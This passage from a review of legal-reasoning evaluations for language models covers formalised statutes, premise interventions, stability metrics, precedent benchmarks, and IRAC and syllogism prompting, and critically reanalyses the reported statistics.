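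Simpson and colleagues also ran a fairer test on nine LegalBench tasks. A language model extracted the facts, and the Aethis system applied the rule. On the hearsay task, this combination got 45 of 47 held-out cases right, compared with 39 for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. But the researchers chose hearsay because it suited their system. On six tasks chosen at random, the combination did not clearly beat Opus 4.7 (p = 0.053).

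In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) had eleven models extract facts, then had either a logic program or the model itself apply an expert's rule to them. The logic program raised the average F1 score from 70.1 to 79.8 across hearsay and two scientific and medical tasks, but only from 75.2 to 75.9 on hearsay alone. Sadowski and Chudziak explain that extraction errors dominate on hearsay. A model has to decide, for example, whether someone is offering a statement to prove that it is true. This is a question of subsumption, and if the model gets it wrong, applying the rule correctly won't fix the answer.

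### When the translation is wrong

A solver can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the formulas it receives, but Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee does not cover finding the right legal text or translating it correctly. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, provide evidence of how often the translation fails. They gave models SARA's 100 tax calculations and counted an answer as right only if it matched the tax owed to the nearest dollar.

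| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 translates the statutes and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 translates the case only | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| o3 calculates the tax itself | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 translates the statutes and the case | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 translates the case only | 81 | 13 | 6 |

When a model translated only the case, it had the hand-written Prolog statutes and five similar cases as examples. A missing answer means the program failed to run properly or took too long. That is often better than a wrong answer, because the taxpayer knows to ask someone else.

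Thirteen of the 66 answers from GPT-5's own translations were wrong. Prolog ran the programs correctly, but they misstated the law or the facts. Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an amount only if two separately written programs agreed on it. GPT-5 then gave only 36 answers, and five of them were wrong. Translations by the same model can evidently share mistakes, so agreement between them is limited evidence that they are right.

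Another safeguard is to test general properties of the translated rules. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes a system for improving legal AI with formally verified law, gives the example that nobody should owe negative tax. A solver searches for a case in which the tax is below zero, and if none exists, the property holds. This would catch some serious errors, but an outdated or misread rule can still have all the expected properties. For example, the pre-2009 version of Rule 6 would pass a test that no period ends on a Sunday, but a solver using it would prove that a response filed on Tuesday, 17 March was on time.

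*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) presents LexGuard, a system for criminal cases that addresses errors about the facts. Separate prosecution and defence agents extract facts and propose statutes from the same account of a case, and a solver checks for inconsistencies. This can reveal, for example, that the agents disagree about whether the accused intended harm. An error in the formal version of a statute would be harder to find this way, because both agents rely on the same version.

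In 1986, Sergot and colleagues wrote that mathematicians can rigorously derive theorems from axioms, but there is no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms, so a formal version of a statute has to develop by trial and error. Their rules at first treated being someone's parent as a permanent fact. When they reached section 47, under which a child can become legitimate if the parents marry later, they had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent.

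## Experiments that supply or change a premise

A solver can prove that a conclusion follows from a set of formulas, but it can't prove that a model used them to reach its answer. Reading the model's trace can't prove this either. To test whether an answer depends on a premise, an experimenter has to change the premise and ask again, as with the filing date in the Sunday deadline example.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) uses this idea to define faithful reasoning. It counts reasoning as faithful if the reasoning takes the same position as the answer and intervening on the reasoning affects the answer. The answer doesn't have to be right. Most legal experiments intervene earlier, on the prompt, by supplying a premise that the model may lack or replacing one that it has. This can show which parts of the prompt the answer depends on, but it leaves open whether the answer also depends on the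 model's written reasoning.

### Adding the stages one at a time

Calais, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested 17 models (counting GPT-5.2's four reasoning settings as four models) on 3,123 four-option questions from the Brazilian bar exam. Law professors had explained the answers for an exam-preparation website, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted each explanation into facts, issue, rules, application and conclusion. Each model first answered without any of this help, then with the facts, then with the facts and the issue, and so on, so each prompt contained everything in the previous one. Just before the rules, an extra prompt added only the name of the law, such as the number of a federal statute.

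In one question, Maria and Pedro lose a civil case, and Maria appeals on the 23rd day after notification. The listed facts only repeat the question, and the issue is whether the appeal is timely and what effect it has. The next prompt names the articles of the Code of Civil Procedure. Under the rules listed next, the limit is 15 days, doubled for co-defendants whose lawyers come from different firms. Applying them gives 30 days, so the appeal is in time. The analysis has to assume that the lawyers come from different firms, because the question states only that Maria and Pedro have separate lawyers.

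The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models. Sabiá-3.1 is a Brazilian model, and Jurema-7B is a small Qwen model with extra training in Brazilian law.

| Model | No help | Facts | + issue | + name of law | + rules | + application | + conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 95 | 94 | 94 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Sabiá-3.1 | 86 | 86 | 88 | 89 | 92 | 96 | 97 |
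| Gemma 3 27B | 61 | 61 | 66 | 67 | 88 | 97 | 98 |
| Jurema-7B | 59 | 63 | 63 | 59 | 70 | 87 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 49 | 51 | 51 | 66 | 76 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44 | 45 | 50 | 48 | 69 | 77 | 85 |

Giving Gemma 3 27B the name of the law raised its accuracy by one point, while giving it the rules themselves raised it by 21. A model that could reproduce the statute would have needed only the name, so much of Gemma's difficulty was a lack of knowledge of the law. GPT-5.2 had little room to improve.

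The gains vary by subject. Averaged over all the models, supplying the rules raised accuracy in electoral law from 53% to 83%, and adding the application didn't change it. In criminal law, the rules added 11 points and the application another 17. This suggests that the electoral questions mostly test whether a model knows the rules, while the criminal ones depend more on applying the rules to the facts.

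It only suggests this, because the supplied help can come very close to stating the answer. One question asks what Hart meant by a "rule of recognition". The supplied rule describes it as setting the criteria by which a society considers its own legal norms valid, and the correct option uses nearly the same words. A model could find that option by comparing the two texts. An application that includes the reasoning leading to a result reveals even more of the answer.

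Errors in the last column have little to do with legal knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 26% of the questions even when the prompt contained the conclusion, so it must often have failed to match the conclusion to the option that expressed it.

The name of a law could also mislead a model. Jurema-7B's accuracy fell from 63% to 59% when the model received the name. In one question, a mechanic causes damage while working for a garage. Brazil's Civil Code makes the employer directly liable, but Jurema-7B wrote that the garage would have to pay only if the mechanic couldn't. Misstated rules were by far the most common error among the cases of this kind that Calais and colleagues examined.

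### What the stability measures count

Calais and colleagues also follow each question through all seven prompts. Number the prompts from 0 (no help) to 6 (everything). They define three measures:

- Errors-to-Success (E2S) is the number of the first prompt that the model answers correctly.
- Success-to-Errors (S2E) is the number of prompts from that first success to the next failure, or 0 if the model never fails again.
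- Stable Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly on every prompt.

GPT-5.2 at its high setting had an average E2S of 0.13 and an average S2E of 0.11, so it usually answered correctly at first and kept the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.93 for E2S and 0.78 for S2E. Stable Accuracy was up to 30 points below ordinary accuracy for mid-sized models, and the gap was smaller for the strongest models.

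Calais and colleagues conclude from this gap that ordinary accuracy overestimates legal ability. The direction of the gap is no evidence for that, because Stable Accuracy can never exceed accuracy without help. A question counts towards Stable Accuracy only if the model gets it right without help and on six further prompts. Only the size of the gap is informative, and a large gap has several possible causes. The model may have guessed the first answer, the added text may have confused it, or its answers may vary from run to run.

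S2E has a more serious flaw. Calais and colleagues take a lower value to mean a more stable model, but the formula gives a higher value to a model that keeps the right answer for longer before losing it. The table shows four possible sequences, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Answers on prompts 0 to 6 | E2S | S2E | Counts towards Stable Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
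| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 4 | 0 | No |
| 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 | 6 | No |

The model in the last row has the worst S2E of the four even though it was right six times in a row, while the model in the third row lost the correct answer immediately and still has a nearly perfect S2E.

Jurema-7B has a higher average S2E than Qwen2.5-7B (1.05 against 0.78), and Calais and colleagues take this as a sign that legal training made the model more fragile. But Jurema-7B also reached its first right answer sooner, so it had more prompts left on which to fail, and its S2E could be larger when it did. The share of questions on which a model loses a right answer would be a better measure and easy to compute from the same data.

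Stable Accuracy is still useful against guessing, because a model that picks one of four options at random is right 25% of the time on a single prompt and almost never on all seven. However, it doesn't distinguish legal reasoning from memorisation. The exams date from 2010 to 2025 and are public, and a model that had memorised the answers would have perfect Stable Accuracy.

Calais and colleagues tried to show that Stable Accuracy reflects coherent reasoning by shuffling each model's results among the questions, separately for each prompt. Accuracy on each prompt stayed the same, but Stable Accuracy collapsed. That would happen with any model for which some questions are easier than others, because shuffling spreads its errors over more questions. The result shows only that right answers don't fall at random, which is a much weaker claim than the one they set out to support.

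### How much answers vary when nothing changes

A model's answer may change after an intervention for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* by asking the same question 20 times. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented, and had OpenAI's o1 summarise each as three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The model then had to choose which party should win. They set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

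Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason for repeating runs still holds. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In one case on commercial speech, the models had to decide whether a restriction went further than necessary, and they weighed the interests differently from one run to the next. The judges had disagreed about these cases too. Ideally, answers about the Sunday deadline would vary much less.

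The percentages overstate how often two runs disagree, because a question counts as unstable even if 19 of 20 answers are the same. If a model picks one party with probability q, two runs differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is about 10% when q is 0.95 and 42% when q is 0.7. An experimenter who runs each version of a prompt once could see different verdicts in about four cases out of ten even if the difference between the prompts had no effect.

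Calais and colleagues tested whether noise caused models to lose right answers by running some models three times, with the options in a different order each time, and taking the majority answer. Qwen2.5-7B's average E2S rose from 1.92 to 2.05, and Jurema-7B's average S2E fell from 1.04 to 0.91. Models still lost right answers, so the researchers attribute the losses to sensitivity to the added guidance rather than noise.

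Three runs are too few to support that. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time whatever help it receives, then with one run per prompt it would be right on all seven prompts only 8% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raises its accuracy on each prompt to 78%, but it would still be right on all seven only 18% of the time. Most of the apparent instability would remain after the vote, even though the guidance had no effect. Comparing the seven different prompts with seven runs of the prompt without help would show how much of the instability the guidance causes.

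### Supplying precedents

*Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (KCL; Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) supplies law to separate what a model knows from how well it reasons. It has 283 multiple-choice questions and 169 essay questions from the Korean bar exam. Each question comes with an average of three to four court decisions that experts cited in explaining the answer. Models answer every question with and without these decisions. This comparison is cleaner than LegalReasonBench's, which used different matters for supplied and researched law.

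The table gives some of the scores as percentages. The third and sixth columns show how much of the shortfall from 100% the precedents removed.

| Model | Multiple choice: alone | With precedents | Shortfall removed | Essays: alone | With precedents | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.1 | 89.3 | 68% | 60.5 | 74.9 | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 53.9 | 84.2 | 66% | 57.5 | 72.8 | 36% |
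| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 40.9 | 74.2 | 56% | 38.9 | 63.0 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3 | 63.8 | 36% | 24.3 | 42.0 | 23% |
| Phi-4-mini | 22.0 | 30.6 | 11% | 6.0 | 18.9 | 14% |

Judging by the first column, Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled much more Korean law than GPT-5, but the two used the precedents about equally well. GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B Instruct started with similar scores and finished ten points apart. Neither result would be visible in a single exam score. Oh and colleagues draw a similar contrast between groups of models. Without the precedents, smaller models trained to reason at length averaged 37.5%, against 43.3% for larger models without that training. With the precedents, the two groups were almost level, at 70.6% and 70.7%.

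Models trained specifically for Korean show the opposite pattern. HCX SEED Think 14B scored higher than gpt-oss 120B on the multiple-choice questions when no precedents were supplied (31.3% to 29.2%), but lower when they were (57.6% to 64.1%). Truncation may explain some of this, since HCX SEED could not take in the longest precedents and gpt-oss could.

The score with precedents depends on finding relevant passages in long texts as well as on reasoning. An average precedent in the multiple-choice set runs to more than 4,600 tokens, and a model may have to find one relevant passage in each of several precedents. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate this skill from the rest. The benchmark also supplies court decisions but not statutes, so a model that has every precedent could still lack a rule it needs.

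Some of the gain may also come from copying. In one essay question, a man sues a friend over an assault and changes his stance after the three-year limitation period has run out. One rubric item gives credit for explaining that suing for only a specified part of a claim doesn't stop the limitation period for the rest. One of the supplied precedents concerns the scope of that effect, so a model could earn the point by restating the precedent without applying it to the dates. Oh and colleagues suggest aligning the rubrics with IRAC in future, which would score stating the rule and applying it separately.

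Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the essays. Its marks correlated with those of human experts at about 0.8, and at about 0.7 on the questions worth the most points. The top model comes from the same family as the grader, so its two-point lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence that it wrote better essays.

### Replacing the legal authority

The gains in these two studies show that models use law supplied to them, but don't show that an answer depends on the law a model cites. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested for that dependence by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the legal authority that the question asked about. The study used seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and told them to name the authority they relied on.

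Their four tasks differ in what counts as an authority:

- In cases from the European Court of Human Rights, it is an article of the Convention. The model decides whether the facts violate Article 8, on private and family life, and then whether the same facts violate Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment.
- In US Supreme Court opinions, it is a subject area. The model decides whether the opinion mainly concerns criminal procedure, and then whether it mainly concerns economic activity.
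- In ContractNLI's non-disclosure agreements, it is a duty that the contract may or may not contain.
- In CaseHOLD, a set of US court excerpts with the holding of a cited case removed, it is the name of that case. The model picks the missing holding from five options.

Models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. When the authority changed, the verdict also changed in 30% to 77% of the human-rights and Supreme Court cases, 43% to 50% of the contracts and 0% to 22% of the CaseHOLD excerpts. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that a model depends on it.

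The conclusion is sensible as a warning to readers of legal explanations. The researchers point out that the naming rate is high partly because the prompt required models to name an authority. Since the rate is near its maximum for every model, it can't distinguish verdicts that depend on the authority from those that don't.

The rates of change are hard to interpret because the correct verdict often stays the same when the authority changes. Each sample had 30 cases, and in half of them the first authority called for a "yes". If none of the 30 human-rights cases violated Article 3, a perfect judge would find 15 violations of Article 8 and none of Article 3, and so would change the verdict in half the cases. For the contracts, the right answer differed between the two duties in 12 of the 30 documents, so a perfect reader would have changed the verdict 40% of the time, slightly less often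 than the models did.

For CaseHOLD, the researchers replaced only the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the excerpt and all five options in place. Changing the name does not change the holding, so a model should keep its answer if the surrounding text is enough to identify the holding. Qwen3-8B, which changed 0% of its answers, may therefore have read the excerpts more carefully than the other models. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name could be redundant in these excerpts, and base their argument mainly on the other three tasks.

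They also measured how often the verdict changes when the authority stays the same. Rewording the question about Article 8 without altering its meaning changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models tested, compared with 31% to 59% when the article changed, so changing the article had an effect beyond that of the wording. They also replaced the second authority with one that has no legal standing, and verdicts changed in 10% to 52% of the human-rights cases. This is a poor baseline for noise, because a model that finds a violation of Article 8 should find no violation of an article that doesn't exist.

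### Cases in which the answer has to change

The most informative results come from cases in which the two authorities lead to different correct verdicts. In these cases, a model that answers both questions correctly changes its verdict every time, while one that answers by coin toss changes it half the time. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed in the full samples and in these cases alone.

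| Model | Supreme Court: all cases | Supreme Court: answers differ | Human rights: all cases | Human rights: answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 60 | 67 | 37 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 52 | 59 | 53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33 | 47 | 41 | 21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 | 37 | 31 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 33 | 33 | 48 |

Only one of the ten restricted figures is clearly above what coin tosses would produce on average, and with 30 cases a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The figures are also low given the models' accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the Supreme Court questions correctly in the main sample. If it had been that accurate on both questions, with independent errors, it would have changed its verdict about 72% of the time. It gave the same answer to both questions in two thirds of the restricted cases, although exactly one of the two subject areas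 was right. The restricted sample may have been harder, and the models were given only the first 6,000 characters of each opinion, so answering "no" to both questions could sometimes be justified by the text they were given.

The published figures for the contracts also show how often the verdict changed when it should have stayed the same. The restricted cases come from the same 30 documents as the full sample, so the last column is the difference between the two counts. Sadhu and colleagues could reproduce Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, only approximately.

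| Model | Changed when the right answers differ | Changed when they are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 12 | 6 of 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |

Together, the models changed 64% of the verdicts that should have changed and 34% of those that should not. The verdicts therefore depended on the duty in question, but far from reliably. Llama-3.1-8B's rates are almost the same in both columns. All six models read the same documents, so the table provides only a small amount of evidence about contracts, regardless of its number of rows.

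An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that a model ignored the authority. Sadhu and colleagues give a made-up example in which prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model might find a violation of Article 8 and also of Article 3, because it understands "inhuman treatment" too broadly. Its Article 3 verdict would be wrong but would still depend on what it took Article 3 to mean. The researchers acknowledge that the test also can't separate the authority from the question, because asking about a different article changes the question. By contrast, the strict-entailment test of contract clauses checked whether the stated reasons imply the answer, whatever the answer depends on.

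Sadhu and colleagues also decoded the model's internal state at the end of each sentence in a trace to estimate which verdict it was leaning towards, and recorded when that estimate stopped changing. In the human-rights cases, the estimate never settled before the model had named the article. This is little evidence that the article came first in the reasoning, because the test could hardly have detected an earlier verdict. Models nearly always repeated the article in their opening sentence, and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence.

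Except for Llama-3.3-70B, the experiment tests models of modest size, and most of the models tested are well behind the current best. Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict in 77% of the full Supreme Court sample, more than any other model, and in 40% of the human-rights sample. The researchers did not run it on the restricted cases, where its results would have been more informative.

### Changing a fact or rewriting the rule

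Lawyers test whether a fact matters by imagining the case without it. As Sadhu and colleagues describe it, FACET, a test by Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula (2026), alters the facts of US tort cases and checks whether a model revises its account of which factors mattered. Models revised their accounts for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones, possibly because they recite the standard factors of a negligence case whether or not those factors matter in the case at hand.

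A model's account of its reasoning can also be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to a common test that counts a trace as unfaithful if it omits a hint in the prompt that affected the answer. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed this test were faithful by other measures. Their tasks were not legal, but the objection applies readily to law, where good writers leave out obvious premises.

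Changing one fact in a criminal case gives a sharper test, because the verdict should flip. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. One case in each pair supports the charge. The other changes a single decisive condition (an element of the offence, the unlawfulness of the act or the culpability of the accused) so that the charge no longer holds. They call a model's tendency to keep the guilty verdict after this change "guilty bias". Scoring both cases in each pair matters because a model could avoid all false guilty verdicts by acquitting everyone.

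They also tried to correct the bias by changing Qwen3-8B's internal states. They compared these states on pairs of cases the model had judged correctly, and used the comparison to find a direction in which to push its states on the cases it got wrong. Depending on the method, the push reversed between 71% and 83% of the false guilty verdicts, but it also weakened the correct guilty verdict in the matched case. The direction seems to reflect a general leaning towards acquittal as well as information about the missing condition. Their editing method, PROSE, therefore tries to correct the false verdict while preserving the correct one.

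Their dataset also includes shortened cases that still contain enough evidence for the charge, alongside shortened cases that don't. If the unsupported version of a case were always the shorter one, a model could take a simpler shortcut and acquit whenever the text was short.

An experiment can also change the major premise. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test on environmental law enforcement, presents the same facts twice, once with the original provision and once with a version altered by GPT-5.5, and has an expected answer for each. In the Sunday deadline example, an experimenter could supply an invented rule that a period ending on a Sunday closes on the Friday before. A model that reasons from the supplied rule must now call the Monday filing late, while one that relies on its memory of Rule 6 will still call it timely. Both would call the filing timely under the original rule, so that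 answer would not show which model was relying on memory.

Models have the same difficulty with real amendments. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that leading models tested on an earlier benchmark, LawShift, failed to follow newly enacted provisions and fell back on outdated concepts from their training data. In practice, a lawyer would want a model to question a supplied rule that looks wrong, so these tests have to make clear that the model should treat the supplied rule as the law.

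A model's judgment should change only in response to legally relevant changes to a case. *Which Changes Matter?* therefore pairs alterations that should affect the judgment, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one, with alterations that shouldn't, such as changing the defendant's wealth or the order of the facts. For the irrelevant alterations, it measures how often the judgment stays the same. For the relevant ones, it measures how often the judgment changes, whether or not the new judgment is correct. If the new facts turn a theft into a fraud, a model that switches from theft to robbery gets full credit on this measure. The paper scores the correctness of the chosen statutes separately, so the two scores need to be read together.

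Lawyers take a long time to check every altered case by hand. *OpenExempt* (2026) avoids this for US bankruptcy law by generating cases and their solutions from a coded version of the statutes, so the program works out the new answer when a fact changes. Its 9,765 problems let researchers lengthen the chain of reasoning or add distracting statements one step at a time. The performance of the 13 models tested dropped sharply once the reasoning became long enough or the distractions appeared. A benchmark with only short, clean problems would not have shown this drop.

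## Experiments that make models reason in IRAC or syllogistic form

An experimenter can change the form of a model's reasoning, rather than a premise, by asking or training it to write in IRAC stages or as a legal syllogism. If the model then gets more questions right, there are three main explanations. It may have reasoned better, for example because it had to state the rule on Sundays before deciding whether a filing was late. It may have benefited from writing more text before its answer, regardless of the headings. Or its answers may have been in a form the grader was more likely to accept.

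### IRAC prompts on the Japanese bar exam

Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2022), in *Legal Prompting*, tested IRAC prompts on Japanese bar exam questions from COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing. For each question, the model decides whether one or more legal articles entail a given statement. With an older GPT-3 model, the best legal prompts got 81.5% of the 2021 questions and 74.3% of the 2022 questions right, compared with 70.4% and 67.9% for the best competition entries.

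A prompt of this kind simply names the stages. For the Sunday deadline, it could read:

> Decide whether the statement is true or false. Approach: issue, rule, application, conclusion.
>
> Premise: [text of Rule 6(a)(1)]
>
> Statement: A judge made an order on Thursday, 5 March 2026 and allowed 10 days for a response. A response filed on Monday, 16 March was on time. True or false?

Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2023), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, repeated the work with GPT-3.5. They compared IRAC and eight similar formulas from law teaching with the standard prompt "Let's think step by step".

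| Prompt | 2021: right answers out of 81 | 2022: right answers out of 109 |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 59 (72.8%) | 82 (75.2%) |
| IRAC | 61 (75.3%) | 77 (70.6%) |
| Best legal formula of 2021 | 65 (80.2%) | 78 (71.6%) |
| Best legal formula of 2022 | 63 (77.8%) | 81 (74.3%) |
| Worked examples from earlier exams | 62 (76.5%) | 86 (78.9%) |

The IRAC prompt scored two questions higher than the step-by-step prompt in one year and five lower in the other. Rewording a prompt that contained no legal formula changed the older model's score by up to three questions, so a lead of two means little. Picking the best of nine formulas after seeing the scores also favours the legal prompts. The best formula in 2021 added an explanation and counterarguments to the usual stages, but in 2022 it scored lower than the step-by-step prompt.

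*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2022 paper as showing that IRAC-style prompts outperform generic step-by-step reasoning. With the older model, the best legal formula beat the step-by-step prompt by 18.5 points in 2021 and 3.7 points in 2022. With GPT-3.5, the best legal formula was 7.4 points ahead in 2021 but 0.9 points behind in 2022.

Another problem is that the IRAC and step-by-step methods differed in the order of their output as well as in legal content. The step-by-step method asked for the reasoning first and the verdict afterwards. In the IRAC answer that Yu, Quartey and Schilder print, GPT-3.5 gives the verdict first. The statement it judges is that a person who owes compensation for an injury may not set it off against money the injured person owes. GPT-3.5 answers "False", then reasons that the person may not do so, which makes the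 statement true. A model like GPT-3.5 writes its answer from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the verdict can't have improved it.

### A syllogism for criminal charges

Jiang and Yang (2023), in *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, asked GPT-3.5 to name the charge in 800 Chinese criminal cases, 100 for each of eight charges. Their prompt explains what a legal syllogism is but doesn't supply the law. A version for the Sunday deadline would be:

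> A legal syllogism has a rule of law as its major premise, the facts as its minor premise and the court's decision as its conclusion.
>
> Case: A US federal judge made an order on Thursday, 5 March 2026 and allowed 10 days for a response. The company filed on Monday, 16 March.
>
> Use a legal syllogism to decide whether the response was on time.

GPT-3.5 named the right charge in 68.5% of cases with the syllogism prompt, 64.5% with a plain request and 58.8% when asked to think step by step. In one case, A kicks B to the ground and takes B's phone. The step-by-step answer treats the two acts separately and concludes that A committed theft and assault. The syllogistic answer seems better reasoned because it starts from the law on robbery, which covers both acts, and reaches the right charge.

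The scores may also depend on whether the model uses the exact name of the charge. When Jiang and Yang tried the plain request on a much larger set of cases, GPT-3.5 was right about 30% of the time, mostly because it used inexact names, such as "drunk driving" where the statutory charge is dangerous driving. A model that begins by stating the statute is more likely to use the statute's name for the offence. Jiang and Yang reduced this problem by choosing common charges on which the plain request worked well, but they didn't give the model a list of charges to choose from. They also report that the syllogism prompt did better on all eight charges, although in their results the score for intentional injury fell from 94% to 91%.

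The order was different on the older GPT-3 model, where the step-by-step prompt scored highest at 49%, followed by the syllogism prompt at 40% and the plain request at 13%. Jiang and Yang warn that these figures are unreliable. With the syllogism prompt, the model sometimes produced hundreds of irrelevant words and could reach its length limit before naming a charge.

### Chain of Logic

Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Logic*, designed a longer procedure for rules with several elements. The prompt contains a worked example for a different rule, followed by the new problem:

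> [Worked example: a different rule, applied in six steps]
>
> Rule: A filing is on time if it arrives by the last day of the period, or if that day is a weekend day or legal holiday and the filing arrives by the end of the next day that is neither.
>
> Facts: The period ended on Sunday, 15 March 2026. The company filed on Monday, 16 March, which was not a legal holiday.
>
> Issue: Was the filing on time? Answer true or false.

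The first step is to label the rule, facts and issue. The model then splits the rule into elements, which here are A (the filing arrived by the last day), B (the last day was a weekend day or holiday) and C (the filing arrived by the end of the next ordinary day). It writes the rule as "A or (B and C)" and answers a question about each element. Finally, it substitutes the answers to get "false or (true and true)" and evaluates this as true.

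The researchers tested this and the earlier IRAC and syllogism prompts on eight LegalBench tasks covering three rules. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with each rule counting equally.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 76.3 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 60.8 |
| IRAC | 57.2 | 90.6 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| Syllogism | 75.5 | 90.1 | 58.4 | 52.2 |
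| Example with ordinary reasoning | 70.1 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 46.4 |
| Chain of Logic | 87.0 | 92.3 | 74.6 | 63.1 |

Averaged over the four models, accuracy was about six points lower with the IRAC and syllogism prompts than with the plain question. Most of GPT-3.5's drop with IRAC came from 54 questions about loan agreements, where its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%.

Chain of Logic helped GPT-3.5 most on diversity jurisdiction questions that required adding up several claims, raising its score on one set of these by 36 points over the plain question. The extra text alone can't explain this, since the prompt with an example of ordinary reasoning also made the model write an explanation and gave no such gain. For GPT-4, Chain of Logic raised accuracy on diversity jurisdiction from 87.1% to 94.3%, but the much shorter syllogism prompt raised it to 94.2%.

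Servantez and colleagues also removed one step at a time. Removing the labels for rule, facts and issue lowered GPT-3.5's score by 25.9 points, while removing the last two steps, which combine the answers logically, lowered it by 5.5 and 3.7. This suggests the labels matter more than the logical steps. However, the researchers attribute these figures to a task with 50 questions, where every change would be a multiple of two points. Five of the six reductions instead match whole numbers of questions on the loan task, which has 54. The loan rule has only two elements, which are easy to combine, so the last steps might matter more for a complicated rule.

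Correct logic also doesn't settle whether the facts satisfy an element. In one question, Dustin, who lives in Arizona and repairs computers in three other states, has a car crash in Oregon on the way to a job in Washington. An Oregon court has jurisdiction if his contacts with the state are sufficient and the claim arises from them. With ordinary reasoning, GPT-3.5 answered that the crash was unrelated to his business. With Chain of Logic, it answered that the claim arose from his contacts because the crash happened in Oregon. The answers differ over subsumption, and the second answer's reason is weak because the location of the crash doesn't by itself connect it to his repair work.

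### IRAC prompts on newer models

Two studies from 2026 test IRAC on newer but still small models. *LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 723 civil-law questions from China's judicial exam, which can have more than one right option. It compared IRAC with a step-by-step prompt while varying the legal articles in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model chose exactly the right options.

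| Articles supplied | Step by step | IRAC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 31.1 | +1.9 |
| From a basic search | 34.3 | 32.2 | −2.1 |
| From a general graph search | 33.8 | 33.5 | −0.3 |
| From a search guided by legal experts' rules | 35.6 | 37.3 | +1.8 |
| Those cited in the official explanation | 34.7 | 37.9 | +3.2 |

IRAC did best with the right articles, which makes sense because organising an analysis around a rule helps only if it is the right rule. But the largest difference is only 23 questions, and none of the differences is clearly larger than chance would produce.

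Whether IRAC helped can depend on the scoring. Without any articles, IRAC raised the share of exactly right answers from 25.5% with a plain question to 31.1%. But it lowered the F1 score, which gives partial credit, from 0.54 to 0.50.

Chen and colleagues got a better result, 41.2% with the right articles, from a syllogistic prompt that asks for provisions, facts and a conclusion. The prompt also includes eleven detailed instructions, some of which are exam technique, such as not selecting too many options and noticing when a question asks for the incorrect statement. The 3.3-point gain over IRAC therefore can't be credited to the syllogism alone.

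*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares IRAC with debate on the COLIEE task. In the debate, three copies of a model take on different expert roles and exchange arguments. They then either negotiate until enough of them agree or vote by ranking the answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three years of exam questions, 264 in all.

| Model | Plain question | IRAC | Debate: agreement | Debate: vote |
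|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
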